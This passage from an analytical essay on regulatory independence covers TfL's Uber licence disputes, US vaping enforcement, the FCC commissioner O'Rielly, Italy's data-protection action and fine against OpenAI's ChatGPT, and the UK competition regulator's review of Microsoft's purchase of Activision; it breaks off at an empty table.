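The Mayor of London (2018) said that the court had vindicated "our stance" and credited the changes to "us standing up for Londoners". This does not fit well with his claim that TfL had decided on its own. Khan had a political stake in the refusal, just as May had one in attacking it. The best reason to think the safety grounds were genuine is that Uber conceded them in court, despite its strong incentive to call them a pretext.

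Passengers were still at risk under the new licence. Between August 2018 and January 2019, 24 people put their own photographs on other drivers' Uber accounts and carried passengers on 14,788 trips. In November 2019 TfL again refused to renew the licence, citing these trips and other breaches. Consultants had also found Uber's control of software changes below standard. TfL's *Uber London Limited found to be not fit and proper* noted that Uber could make changes and show a magistrate that it was fit by the time of the appeal.

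Uber appealed. In *Uber London Limited v Transport for London* (2020), the Westminster Magistrates' Court judge, Tanweer Ikram, had to decide whether Uber was fit and proper on the evidence before him that September. Uber's barrister saw "just no purpose" in arguing about whether TfL had been right in 2019. A senior manager admitted that Uber had wrongly given TfL the impression that it had dealt with the photo fraud, and he called an early internal audit, which missed 13 of the drivers, "a disaster". But regulatory breaches had fallen from 55 in the third quarter of 2018 to 4 in the second quarter of 2020, and two consultancies, one of them working for TfL, now rated the software controls adequate. TfL's head of licensing still wanted more time to be confident that the improvements would last. Ikram granted an 18-month licence on agreed conditions. Although Uber had won the appeal, he ordered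 it to pay TfL's costs of £374,770.

The appeal resolved the dispute without either side having to back down, because the court considered whether Uber was fit to hold a licence at the time of the appeal. TfL could have been right in 2017 and Uber could still get a licence in 2018. This gave Uber a strong reason to fix the problems TfL had complained about. Politicians had no part in the court's decision. It also helped that the app kept working, so the petitioners never lost the service, whereas drivers in 1974 faced the seat-belt interlock every time they started the car.

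The drawback was that Uber carried passengers for nine months after TfL first found it unfit, and for ten months after the second refusal. Taxi drivers sued, but the High Court upheld TfL's decision to let Uber trade during the second appeal, according to Brick Court Chambers' *Administrative Court upholds Transport for London's decision not to prevent Uber* (2020). Cab drivers also accused Arbuthnot of bias, because her husband was a consultant to a firm whose clients included a Qatari state fund that had reportedly invested in Uber. She said neither of them had known about the investment, and she stopped hearing Uber cases. The drivers lost that challenge too, The Independent reported.

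Both refusals count as settled on conditions, and TfL was unchanged afterwards. The 2020 ruling was closer to an override, because TfL had doubts about whether Uber was ready. Even so, TfL told Fortune (2020) that its refusal had led Uber to make safety changes and that the short licence would allow close monitoring. TfL may have taken its neutral position in 2018 partly to end a row with the government, but Uber's concessions are enough to explain it, and TfL refused the licence again in 2019.

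### Flavoured e-cigarettes

On 11 September 2019 Trump told reporters in the Oval Office that his administration would ban all e-cigarette flavours, including mint and menthol, except tobacco, according to AJMC's *Trump Administration Seeks to Rid Market of Flavored e-Cigarettes* (2019). The announcement came amid growing alarm about teenage vaping, hundreds of cases of a mysterious lung illness and six deaths, according to Mukherjee's *The FDA Moves to Ban Flavored E-Cigs. What Happens Next?* (2019).

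The FDA needed no new law for this. Glantz (2020) explains in *FDA announces enforcement plan for some flavored e-cigs; local action remains key* that all e-cigarettes were then being sold illegally, because none had the required authorisation. The agency had chosen not to enforce the rule. The "ban" was therefore a promise to start enforcing it, which the administration could narrow without a vote.

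It did so within four months. On 2 January 2020 the FDA issued a non-binding statement of its enforcement priorities, summarised in its *Spotlight on Science* (2020). The flavour restrictions now applied only to cartridges, the small prefilled pods sold by companies such as Juul, and menthol was exempt along with tobacco. The FDA would act against other flavoured products mainly if their makers marketed them to minors or did too little to keep minors from buying them. It expected "minimal impact" on vape shops, according to Consultant360.

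There were defensible reasons for a narrower policy. According to Healio's *FDA bans most e-cigarette flavors* (2020), the health secretary, Alex Azar, argued that it protected children while leaving alternatives for adults who wanted to quit smoking. Surveys suggested that teenagers who vaped cartridges much preferred mint and fruit to menthol. Investigators had also linked most of the lung illnesses to an additive in cannabis vapes, which made action much less urgent. These reasons don't explain why the policy was so lenient on flavoured disposables, which teenagers soon switched to.

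The evidence of political motives is of mixed quality. Counter Tobacco's *FDA Issues Official Guidance on New Federal Flavor Ban* (2020) blames industry lobbying, but it comes from a campaign against tobacco. In November 2019, press reports citing unnamed officials said Trump had refused to approve the plan because he feared that job losses would lose him votes. The most direct evidence came from Trump, who posted while campaigning in September 2024 that he had "saved Flavored Vaping in 2019". He may have exaggerated his role, but the claim fits the earlier reports and the timing.

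The FDA therefore backed down in part, since it did act against fruit and mint cartridges, and its powers did not change. "Backed down" is slightly misleading because it implies that the FDA had its own position, when the same president had announced the ban.

### Juul

The FDA also suspended an order against Juul, the company most associated with teenage vaping, but mostly not because of political pressure. On 23 June 2022 it refused to authorise Juul's products and ordered them off the market. It found the company's toxicology data insufficient and in places contradictory, including on whether harmful chemicals might leach from the pods into the liquid. The next day a federal appeals court in Washington paused the order while it considered Juul's request for a longer delay. Juul argued that the FDA had overlooked thousands of pages of its data. On 5 July the agency suspended the order itself,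 saying the application raised scientific issues that needed more review.

In June 2024 the FDA withdrew its refusal of Juul's application, citing new court rulings and its own further review, and returned the application to pending status. It authorised Juul's device and its tobacco and menthol pods in July 2025.

There is strong evidence against special favour for Juul, though the suspicion is reasonable because Trump was back in office by then and had promised to "save Vaping again". The refusal had formally ended a year earlier and had had no practical effect for three years. The FDA had also authorised menthol e-cigarettes from a rival, NJOY, in June 2024 under President Joe Biden, so a similar firm got the same treatment under a president of the other party. The best-known congressional pressure over Juul came from Democrats such as Senator Richard Durbin, who wanted it off the market.

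None of the four marks for a decision fits the Juul case well. The court paused the FDA's order but never cancelled it, and the FDA dropped it for legal and scientific reasons. The case should not be counted as a retreat under political pressure.

### The commissioner who lost his second chance

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates American broadcasting and telecoms. Three of its five commissioners, including the chair, belong to the president's party, as National Law Review's *The Making* (2020) explains. In 2020 Trump wanted it to act against social media companies, which had begun to fact-check or remove some of his posts. On 28 May he signed an order telling the Commerce Department to ask the FCC to "clarify" Section 230, the law that protects online platforms from lawsuits over what their users post.

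Michael O'Rielly, a Republican commissioner since 2013, said in June that he had "reservations" about whether Congress had given the FCC any authority over the matter, according to MediaPost's *Trump Rescinds Renomination Of Republican FCC Commissioner*. In a speech on 29 July he argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech limits the government, not private companies, and that people should therefore reject demands that companies "curate or publish speech in a certain way". He added that he was not criticising Trump, who he said had the right to ask for a review of the law.

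O'Rielly was waiting for the Senate to confirm him for another term when the White House withdrew his nomination on 3 August without giving a reason. The FCC opened the Commerce Department's petition to public comment the same day. The petition would have needed the votes of all three Republican commissioners, including O'Rielly, because the two Democrats were hostile to it. One of the Democrats, Jessica Rosenworcel, had warned against turning the FCC into "the President's speech police".

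Another possible explanation is that Senator James Inhofe, an Oklahoma Republican, was already blocking the nomination, as RCR Wireless' *White House withdraws O'Rielly's FCC re-nomination* (2020) reports. Inhofe wanted O'Rielly to promise to vote against the FCC's approval of a 5G network run by Ligado, which the Defense Department opposed. RBR's *O'Rielly Speaks, One Day After Inhofe Re-Nom Halt* confirms that Inhofe's block came before the speech. O'Rielly played down the affair in testimony to a House subcommittee that September. In *Statement of FCC Commissioner Michael O'Rielly* (2020), he says that nobody demanded his support for any position or put pressure on him, and that he learned of the withdrawal in "a very short phone call".

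Reprisal over Section 230 is still the more likely explanation. The FCC had approved Ligado unanimously, so that dispute gave the White House no reason to single out O'Rielly. The stronger evidence is that in September Trump nominated Nathan Simington to succeed him, a Commerce Department official who had reportedly worked on the Section 230 petition. O'Rielly's testimony is also compatible with reprisal, because a president who can replace a commissioner doesn't need to pressure him first. The remaining commissioners could see the risk to themselves without anyone contacting them.

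On 15 October the FCC's Republican chairman, Ajit Pai, announced that he would start a rulemaking on Section 230. *Statement of Chairman Pai on Section 230* (Pai, 2020) cited advice from the FCC's chief lawyer that the agency had the authority, and support for reform in both parties. *Pallone & Doyle Demand Answers from Pai Regarding White House Involvement* (House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats, 2020) linked the announcement to O'Rielly's treatment and asked Pai whether the White House had contacted him about it. The source is partisan, but the sequence of events it describes is accurate.

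Trump then lost the election. The Senate confirmed Simington by 49 votes to 46 on 8 December, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump FCC Pick Simington Confirmed Over Democrats' Objection* (2020), but this was too late to help Trump. In January Pai said he would not go ahead with the proposed changes (JURIST, *Outgoing FCC chairman says he will not pursue proposed changes to*, 2021). According to S&P Global, his reason was a lack of time before his departure. Rosenworcel became acting chairwoman and did not favour the petition.

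The FCC had taken no enforcement action, so the only decision to mark is its long-standing practice of leaving Section 230 alone. That practice held only because the election came first, since the FCC's chairman had already moved towards what the president wanted. The regulator's mark is "leader removed", though O'Rielly was one of five members and not the head.

Presidents of both parties have pressed the FCC on general policy. Scott Wallsten's *President Trump vs. Integrity and Independence*, published by the Technology Policy Institute, notes that Barack Obama publicly stated how he wanted the agency to regulate broadband. Trump's request for a review of Section 230 was the same kind of oversight, and it would be inconsistent to object to it on the ground that he wanted the agency to do more. His withdrawal of Commissioner Michael O'Rielly's renomination was different because it punished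 a member for doubting that the requested action was lawful.

In 2020, before the Supreme Court expanded presidents' power to dismiss commissioners, O'Rielly's fixed term was supposed to shield him from the president. Wallsten's main point is that the term had expired, so Trump could get rid of him without dismissing him. Portugal's government had dropped the head of its competition authority in much the same way.

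A commissioner who hopes for a second term has a reason to please the president as the first one ends. A single, longer term would remove that incentive, but it would also take away an elected government's one routine chance to judge a commissioner's record and choose somebody better.

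## 2023 to 2026: Italy's order against ChatGPT

Unlike American communications commissioners, the four members of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, serve a single long term. Parliament elects them for seven years and cannot re-elect them. The board that acted against ChatGPT took office in July 2020, more than two years before Giorgia Meloni became prime minister in a coalition that included Matteo Salvini's League. Its president was Pasquale Stanzione, a law professor.

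The authority had moved quickly against popular apps before. According to Garante Privacy's *Press Room*, it restricted TikTok's use of Italians' data in January 2021, after the death of a girl from Palermo. By May TikTok had removed more than 500,000 accounts of Italian children under 13. In February 2023 the authority acted against Replika, a companion chatbot.

### The emergency order

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI confirmed that it could also have revealed names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of subscribers' payment cards. The Garante learned of the fault from the press and opened an investigation without waiting for a complaint. On 30 March Stanzione signed an emergency order alone, which the authority's rules allow in urgent cases if the board later ratifies it.

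The GDPR lets a company use personal data only on one of a short list of legal grounds. They include a person's consent, a contract with that person, and a "legitimate interest" of the company that the person's own rights do not outweigh. Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*, list four findings behind the order:

- OpenAI had not told users, or other people whose data it collected, what it did with the data.
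- It had no proper legal ground for collecting personal data to train its models.
- ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people, although the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate.
- Nothing checked users' ages, although OpenAI's own terms reserved the service for people aged 13 and over.

Stanzione ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy until the investigation ended, and gave it 20 days to explain what it was doing about the findings. OpenAI blocked access from Italy because a chatbot can't answer people without processing what they type, though the order did not explicitly require it to take ChatGPT offline. The order came from Stanzione, not the government, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under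 review* (2023).

Salvini attacked the order on Instagram three days after Stanzione signed it. According to iTnews Asia, he argued that practically all online services raise privacy concerns and that the ban could harm Italian business and innovation. He also hoped for a quick solution that would restore the service. This was interference because the case was still open, but it was mild because he did it in public and had no vote on the board and no power to dismiss its members.

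He also had a point about proportion. Pollicino and De Gregorio, two law scholars, note in *The lessons learned from Italy's ban of ChatGPT* (2023) that the order did not explain how it took account of people's freedom to use ChatGPT. They think that talking to OpenAI first could have avoided the ban, and that Stanzione might have done better to involve the other board members earlier. They also mention reports that Italian downloads of VPNs, which hide a user's location, rose by 400 percent after the news. The leak prompted the investigation, but none of the four findings concerned it. All four problems had existed since ChatGPT's launch four months earlier, which makes it harder to see why the authority could not wait a week for a meeting.

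### Nine demands

OpenAI offered a meeting on 3 April, and its managers spoke to the board by video two days later. On 6 and 7 April the company wrote that it was willing to cooperate and asked the authority to lift the restriction. On 8 April, six days after Salvini's post, the board ratified Stanzione's order.

Three days later, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set out nine demands. OpenAI had until 30 April to meet the first seven, and the restriction would lapse once it had met them in full. OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had done so, and ChatGPT returned to Italy the same day. The table compares the demands with OpenAI's responses, as recorded in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the later decision to fine the company.

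| Demand | What OpenAI did | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Publish a notice to users and non-users about the use of their data for training | Published a privacy policy and help pages covering training | Yes |
| 2. Let people object to the use of data about them that came from third parties | Offered a form and an email address for objections and deletion | Yes |
| 3. Correct false personal data, or delete it if correction is technically impossible | Was still researching correction; accepted requests by form or email | Partly |
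| 4. Show the notice before sign-up and to returning users | Put links on the home, login and sign-up pages and in a window for returning users | Yes |
| 5. Stop relying on the contract with users as the legal ground for training | Switched to legitimate interest | Yes |
| 6. Let users opt out of training on their own data | Added an opt-out form | Yes |
| 7. Ask users' age and keep out those who give an age under 18 | Kept out those under 13; admitted those aged 13 to 17 who said a parent had consented | Partly |
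| 8. Submit a plan for real age verification by 31 May and start it by 30 September | Listed options in May; told the authority on 29 September that it had chosen a contractor, Yoti | Partly |
| 9. By 15 May, run an information campaign in all the main media, with content agreed with the authority | Arranged a newspaper interview and advertisements without agreeing them first | No |

Lewis Silkin's *At the speed of AI* (2023), a law firm's note, calls the service's return a "U-turn" in its title, and the table gives that reading some support. The board had insisted on full compliance with the first seven demands, yet it let the service return when OpenAI had met two of them only in part. OpenAI told Fortune (2023) that it had "addressed or clarified" the issues, which is not quite the same as saying it had fixed them.

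The gaps look more like practical limits than a political retreat. Nobody in 2023 knew how to make a language model reliably stop repeating a false statement about a person, and the authority had allowed for this by accepting deletion instead. The gap on age was narrow, because the board's eighth demand would have admitted teenagers with parental consent from September. Until then OpenAI took a teenager's word that a parent had agreed, but the seventh demand also relied on users' word, since a child could pass the age gate by typing an earlier birth year.

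The authority got most of what it asked for. OpenAI changed its legal ground for training, gave non-users a way to object, and began asking for birth dates. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), which is sceptical about most European enforcement against AI companies, credits the ban with concrete changes to a product that hundreds of millions of people used. The emergency order therefore counts as settled on conditions, with no change to the regulator. Salvini got the quick return he had hoped for, but the authority had used the same method against TikTok two years earlier, restricting first and negotiating afterwards.

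The board kept investigating OpenAI afterwards, alongside a task force of European data protection authorities. In January 2025 it blocked DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, two days after asking the company for information. In October 2025 it stopped Clothoff, an app that makes fake nude images of real people. If the board had learned to avoid trouble with ministers, it would probably have been slower to block another popular chatbot.

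### The fine

The information campaign caused the longest dispute. On 15 May 2023 OpenAI told the authority that it had met the demand through an interview in *La Repubblica* with its technology chief, Mira Murati, and advertising space in two newspapers. It also offered to make an educational video with the authority. Three days later the authority objected strongly because OpenAI had not consulted it on any of this. OpenAI then proposed messages on national television and radio. The authority replied in June that the plans were below expectations and unlikely to reach the people whose data OpenAI had used. It also refused to let OpenAI use its logo.

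The authority opened formal proceedings on 26 January 2024 and reached its decision on 2 November, which it announced on 20 December. It fined OpenAI €15 million for five infringements:

- failing to notify the authority of the leak of March 2023;
- training models without first identifying a legal ground;
- an inadequate privacy policy;
- having no system to verify users' ages;
- failing to run the information campaign.

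The authority also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online, with content that it would approve. Chiara (2025) asked in the subtitle of *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance* whether this was the last episode of the saga.

OpenAI's appeal automatically suspended the campaign. In March 2025 the Rome court also suspended the fine, on condition that OpenAI provide a bank or insurance guarantee for the full amount.

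A commentator for the Cross-Border Data Forum had doubts about the size of the fine, which was close to the €20 million that the same authority had imposed on Clearview AI, a company notorious for collecting images of people's faces on a huge scale. But he thought the findings were hard to dispute, because OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in Europe with clear disregard for basic data protection rules. Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and Germany also opened investigations in 2023. By March 2026 none had published a final decision about the launch period, so the Italian fine was the only one in Europe.

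### Why the court annulled the fine

The Tribunale di Roma (2026), the city's court of first instance, annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026. Judge Damiana Colla accepted the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal, that the Garante had no power to decide the case, and did not examine the other nine. She therefore did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken the law.

The ruling depended on the GDPR's "one-stop shop". When a company handles data across several EU countries, the authority in the country of its main or only EU establishment leads the case, and the other authorities cooperate with it. If a company has no establishment in the EU, there is no lead authority, and each national authority can act against it on its own territory. OpenAI had no EU establishment when ChatGPT launched. It set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before Stanzione's order, but the Irish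 authority did not formally recognise it as OpenAI's EU establishment until 15 February 2024, less than three weeks after the Italian proceedings opened.

The Garante argued that the date of an infringement decides who has the power to punish it. It had therefore sent Ireland the files on continuing infringements and kept the files on those it considered complete. Failure to report a leak on time, for example, is complete once the legal deadline passes. The Garante relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, where the national authorities sit together. The board wrote that the question of a change in a company's establishment arises "mainly" with continuing infringements.

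Judge Colla relied on the same opinion and reached the opposite conclusion. She read "mainly" to mean that such cases were the most common, not the only ones. The European board's opinion also set a clear cut-off, under which a case moves to the new lead authority unless another authority has already taken a final decision. The Garante took its final decision almost nine months after Ireland recognized the subsidiary. She added that a court should not have to settle how long each infringement lasted, which is a question about the merits, before it knows which authority may decide the merits. Other national authorities had handed their files on OpenAI to Ireland. Because the question was new, she left each side to pay its own costs.

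Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, find the Rome court's reasoning unpersuasive. They argue that the court explained why Italy had lost the case but not how Ireland could punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had any presence there, and that if Ireland can't, no authority can. Their example is DeepSeek, which about a dozen authorities are investigating and which has no EU establishment. Under the court's reasoning, it could set one up a month before the first fine and stop every pending case. The EU's AI Act avoids this problem for the most general AI models by giving them a single supervisor, the EU AI Office.

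The law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) takes the calmer view that the case merely moves to the Irish authority, which will presumably take up the alleged infringements. The 2019 opinion supports this view, since the European board wrote that a pending case continues under the new lead authority. But the opinion is not binding law, and Christakis and Monga are right that the EU's Court of Justice has not settled the point. Even if the Irish authority has the power to take over the case, the events at issue were already a year old when it became the lead authority.

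When PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* described the case in June 2026, the Garante could still appeal to the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court. Later that month, ADVANT Nctm wrote that the Italian chapter was closed "for now". Neither reported an appeal.

The fine therefore counts as overridden, though no politician was involved. The ruling does not affect the 2023 emergency order. No EU country had the lead authority when Stanzione signed it, and the judge noted that the GDPR lets any national authority take provisional measures in urgent cases even when there is a lead authority. The quick, much-criticised order changed ChatGPT, but the careful decision nineteen months later had no lasting effect.

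A Cross-Border Data Forum commentator wondered whether fear of harming innovation had influenced Europe's privacy regulators, since their many investigations in 2023 led to so little. That would be anticipatory restraint across Europe. The GDPR's one-stop shop is a simpler explanation for the authorities that passed their files to the Irish regulator, but it does not explain why none of them reached a decision in the ten months before OpenAI's Irish establishment was recognized.

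### The board under investigation

In late 2025, while the appeal was pending, *Report*, an investigative programme on Italian public television, alleged that one member of the authority's board had visited the headquarters of Meloni's party shortly before the board voted to sanction the programme. It also alleged that the authority had been too lenient with Meta over its smart glasses and that board members had misused expenses. Stanzione rejected the accusations as unfounded.

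Opposition parties called on the whole board to resign. Meloni replied that removing it was not the government's decision, and she was right, because the law gives a prime minister no role in dismissing members. The board refused to resign.

The programme had its own dispute with the authority over a sanction for a broadcast about the then culture minister. *La tutela dei dati personali tra diritto di cronaca e giornalismo d'inchiesta* (Maurelli, 2026) describes the Rome court's January 2026 ruling on the sanction as a turning point in the balance between privacy and press freedom. The dispute does not make the allegations false, but it is a reason for someone other than the programme to check them.

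In January 2026 it emerged that prosecutors were investigating the board for suspected corruption, and one of its members, Guido Scorza, resigned that month. In June Ottopagine's *Garante Privacy, la Corte dei conti indaga sulle spese del collegio* (2026) reported that the Court of Auditors, which oversees the use of public money, was examining the board's expenses, including taxi rides without proper records and disputed reimbursements.

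The authority continued enforcement with three board members. On 9 July it fined the company behind Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, €158,000 over its privacy notices, late paperwork and weak protection of minors, according to Radiocor's *AI*. By mid-November it had also fined Meta €805 million, according to Garante Privacy's *Facebook*. The Meta fine is some evidence that the board did not favour the company, though a board under suspicion also has a reason to look severe.

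Scorza's resignation should not count against the authority's record in the ChatGPT dispute. Nothing connects it to Salvini's criticism, which was nearly three years old by then.

### Can independence become immunity?

The legal protections that kept Salvini from acting against the board in 2023 also kept anyone else from removing it in 2025. A prime minister can sack a minister accused of misusing expenses, and voters can punish his party, but neither has that power over a member of the Garante. The authority also polices journalists' use of personal data, so it had the power to punish a programme that was investigating it. On this view, independence shielded the board's members from the ordinary consequences of misconduct as well as protecting their decisions.

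Defenders of regulatory independence can reply that it was never meant to cover personal conduct. Prosecutors investigated the authority for corruption and auditors checked its taxi receipts, without having any say over whom it fined. A court also reviewed its decision against OpenAI without deference. None of these checks required giving politicians power over privacy cases.

They can also point out that in April 2023 a power to dismiss the board would have belonged to a government whose deputy prime minister wanted ChatGPT back online. In late 2025, one allegation was that a board member was too close to the prime minister's party, so letting her government dismiss the board and shape the next one would have been a strange remedy.

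The argument about who would hold the power seems to me much the stronger of the two. Criminal law and audits can deal with bribes and false claims, but not with favouritism, poor judgement or a loss of public trust, and they are slow. More than six months after the first broadcasts, the auditors were still at work and three of the four members remained in office. The GDPR allows dismissal for serious misconduct, but it matters a great deal who decides what counts as serious misconduct. Only the Court of Justice can dismiss the EU's own data protection supervisor, and only at the request of the EU's political institutions.

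Parliament was slow to use a more ordinary means of control, appointing the authority's members. On 2 July 2026, almost six months after Scorza left, Stanzione used his annual report to ask both chambers to fill the seat urgently, as Radiocor's *Privacy* reported. Such delays are normal in Italy. Becchi (2026), in *I ritardi nelle nomine alle autorità indipendenti*, examined nine independent authorities and found that the leadership of each had been renewed late at least once in the past twelve years. Where the government has a role in the appointment, it caused most of the delay in two cases out of three, before parliament was involved.

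Appointments also let parties regain the influence they lose by being unable to dismiss anyone. In November 2026 the government's choice to lead Italy's anti-corruption authority, a former member of parliament for Salvini's League, withdrew after critics questioned his independence. The government then nominated a former university rector, whom a parliamentary committee approved on 2 December, almost three months after the previous leadership's term ended.

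## 2023 to 2026: Britain's competition regulator and Microsoft's purchase of Activision

British ministers have more power over the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) than Italy's government has over the Garante. They appoint its chair, send it written priorities and usually have the votes in Parliament to change the law that governs it. But when the CMA blocked Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard in April 2023, the people who made the decision answered to neither ministers nor the CMA's own board.

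### The panel

The CMA reviews mergers in two phases. In Phase 1 it asks whether a deal might substantially reduce competition. If so, the deal can go to Phase 2, an in-depth inquiry that normally lasts up to 24 weeks. A small group from an independent panel makes the Phase 2 decision. The panel has about 30 members, according to *Refining the UK competition regime*, an analysis by the law firm Macfarlanes. The business secretary appoints them through an open competition from fields such as economics, law, finance and business.

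CMS's *Wide-ranging changes proposed to the UK mergers and markets regimes* explains that the law separates these groups from the board to provide "a fresh pair of eyes". Officials who have spent months building a case against a merger may read new evidence as confirming their case. The separation also means that ministers can pressure the CMA's chair or chief executive, but neither has a vote. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) traces the panel system back to 1948.

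### The block

Microsoft agreed in January 2022 to buy Activision, the maker of *Call of Duty*, for $69 billion. The inquiry group, chaired by Martin Coleman, blocked the deal on 26 April 2023 because of its likely effect on cloud gaming. Cloud gaming services run games on remote computers and stream them to players, who don't have to download them or own a powerful machine. The market was small but growing fast. Microsoft had its own cloud gaming service, and the group feared that the company would keep Activision's games from rival services or supply them on worse terms.

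Microsoft had offered to license the games to rivals, but Coleman's group rejected the offer because it would have let Microsoft set standard terms for a market whose future business models nobody could yet foresee. The European Commission, which shared the group's worry about the purchase, accepted a similar offer in May, with licences lasting ten years.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called the block bad for Britain and said that the EU was now a more attractive place to start a business. The company also lobbied the British government, including the chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, as Reuters' *Microsoft-Activision Blizzard deal criticism sparks U.K. overhaul of merger assessment regime* (2023) reports. In May Hunt said publicly that he did not want to undermine regulators' independence, but that they should understand their wider responsibilities for economic growth. Because he spoke a few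 weeks after the block, while Microsoft was lobbying him to rescue the deal, nearly all listeners must have known he had the competition regulator in mind, though a remark about all regulators would otherwise count as oversight.

### The second deal

On 19 May the CMA gave notice that it intended to make the block final, and Microsoft appealed to a specialist tribunal. On 11 July a federal judge in California refused the FTC's request to halt the deal in the United States. The same day, Microsoft and the CMA agreed to pause the appeal, and the CMA said it was ready to consider a restructured deal. This was unusual, because an inquiry group's final report normally ends the CMA's review.

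Microsoft first tried to save the original deal. On 25 July it argued that circumstances had changed since April, for four reasons set out in Macfarlanes' *Mission complete*. The European Commission had made the licensing promises legally binding. Sony, one of the fiercest complainants, had signed an agreement to keep *Call of Duty* on its consoles. The American and British court cases had produced new evidence. Microsoft was also negotiating with Ubisoft, a French games company, over streaming rights.

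The inquiry group rejected all four. It reasoned that contracts with a few existing rivals would not protect future ones, especially those with new business models. On 22 August the CMA prohibited the original deal worldwide. Microsoft submitted a new one the same day, and the CMA reviewed it from the beginning as a separate merger, according to the CMA's *Microsoft submits new deal for review* (2023). Before Microsoft bought Activision, Ubisoft would acquire the right to stream Activision's current games, and any released in the next 15 years, everywhere outside the European Economic Area. The new deal addressed the group's three objections to the licensing offer.

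| Objection to Microsoft's first offer | What the second deal provided |
|---|---|
| It covered games that players bought outright, but not subscription services offering many games | Ubisoft could license the games for any business model, including subscriptions |
| It did too little for services that do not run on Windows | Ubisoft could require Microsoft, for a fee, to adapt the games to other operating systems |
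| It would have fixed standard terms across the market | Ubisoft would agree terms with each service, and could not give Microsoft exclusive rights or better prices |

The CMA still worried that Microsoft might later try to escape or renegotiate the contract, so Microsoft and Activision accepted legal undertakings that let the CMA enforce it and appoint a trustee to monitor it. The CMA cleared the deal on 13 October 2023.

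### Why the outcome changed

The dates don't fit well with the idea that political pressure changed the CMA's position. Hunt spoke in May, and that month the CMA moved to make the block final. It showed no public sign of flexibility until 11 July, eleven weeks after the block. That November, Sarah Cardell, the CMA's chief executive, said that no politician, adviser or official had tried to influence the decision. She had an obvious interest in saying so, and Hunt's remark was at least a gentle attempt to influence it. But the group that decided the original case did not answer to her or to Hunt.

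The American ruling explains the timing much better, since the CMA offered to look at a new deal the same day. By then the CMA was the last major authority standing in the way. A regulator that blocks a worldwide deal alone gets all the blame for stopping it, and it may also doubt its own judgement once others have disagreed. The ruling gave Microsoft a reason to move too. Giving up streaming rights to satisfy the British could have been pointless while an American court might still have stopped the purchase, but after 11 July Microsoft had to do so to complete the deal.

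The CMA was as isolated in August as it had been in July, but it still refused to accept the promises that had satisfied the European Commission. It approved the deal only after Microsoft gave up control of the rights at the centre of the case, so the CMA's isolation does not explain the terms of the approval.

There are two reasons to doubt that the better remedy fully explains why the CMA changed its decision. First, the CMA prefers structural remedies, such as selling a business, to behavioural ones, which are promises about future conduct. Macfarlanes notes that it took the "novel step" of classing a 15-year licence as structural, which was a generous reading. Second, the CMA had to depart from its usual process to let Microsoft try again, and Reuters wrote that it "tore up its own rule book".

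Most likely, the American ruling got both sides talking and the Ubisoft sale settled the matter. The decision therefore counts as settled on conditions, and the regulator as unchanged when the deal closed. The CMA did change its procedures. Microsoft and Activision had complained that nobody made the full extent of the objections clear to them, and Macfarlanes agrees that little time was left in Phase 2 when they understood what the CMA would accept. In November 2023 the CMA proposed to show companies its case and discuss remedies earlier. Coleman pointed out that Smith had accepted Microsoft shared the responsibility and should have found the solution earlier.

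### Growth first

Labour won the general election of July 2024. Little in its manifesto suggested that it wanted a different competition regime, according to Macfarlanes' *The likely implications for UK competition policy of Andy Burnham's premiership*, which dates the change in approach to a speech that the prime minister, Keir Starmer, gave to global investors. On Christmas Eve 2024, Starmer, the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, and the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, wrote to more than ten regulators to demand ideas for promoting growth. The pressure on the CMA came mainly from the British government, though Ofcom, the communications regulator, would soon face American pressure as well.

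On 13 January 2025, the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, and Cardell replied in *Response to correspondence from government* (Bokkerink and Cardell, 2025) that the CMA was "fully supportive" of the focus on growth. Eight days later Bokkerink left, about two years into a five-year term. Officially, he resigned and Reynolds "accepted" his resignation, but City AM's *New CMA chair to take pro-growth approach after Reeves intervention* says ministers had "effectively ousted" him. The Guardian, quoted at length by the blogger Lawson in *CMA* (2026), reported that his departure was meant to send a signal to business while Reeves and Reynolds were at the Davos summit.

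Because Bokkerink resigned, ministers never had to show that they had legal grounds to dismiss him. Doug Gurr, who had run Amazon's British business, replaced him, at first as interim chair.

Ministers also have a milder instrument, the strategic steer, a published statement of the government's priorities for the CMA that is usually issued once per parliament. The May 2025 steer mentioned growth at least 17 times, according to City AM's *CMA handed 'strategic steer' as government pushes pro-growth agenda*. Reuters reported that ministers used the steer to tell the CMA to minimise uncertainty for businesses and act in a more timely and transparent way.

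A public statement of general policy is ordinary oversight, but in 2025 the government acted in the wrong order. It pushed out the chair in January and only afterwards consulted on the steer that a chair was supposed to follow. Anyone reading the steer in May knew that ministers had pushed out a chair they thought insufficiently keen on growth. In Gurr's first week, a group of Labour members of parliament also wrote to him and Cardell to call for a "rapid review" of all the CMA's ongoing work. This came closer to interference than the steer did, because ongoing work includes open cases against named companies.

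### Fewer interventions

The CMA adopted a programme it called the "4Ps", for pace, predictability, proportionality and process. It set itself faster targets, became more willing to accept behavioural remedies and took a less interventionist approach to global mergers such as Microsoft's. It maintained that its legal assessment of mergers had not changed, but the law firm Slaughter and May compiled figures that suggest it had. The third column of the table gives the share of Phase 1 cases that reached a case review meeting, an internal discussion held only for mergers that may raise serious issues. The last column gives the share in which the CMA found a substantial lessening of competition.

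| Year (April to March) | Phase 1 decisions | Reached a case review meeting | Competition problem found |
|---|---|---|---|
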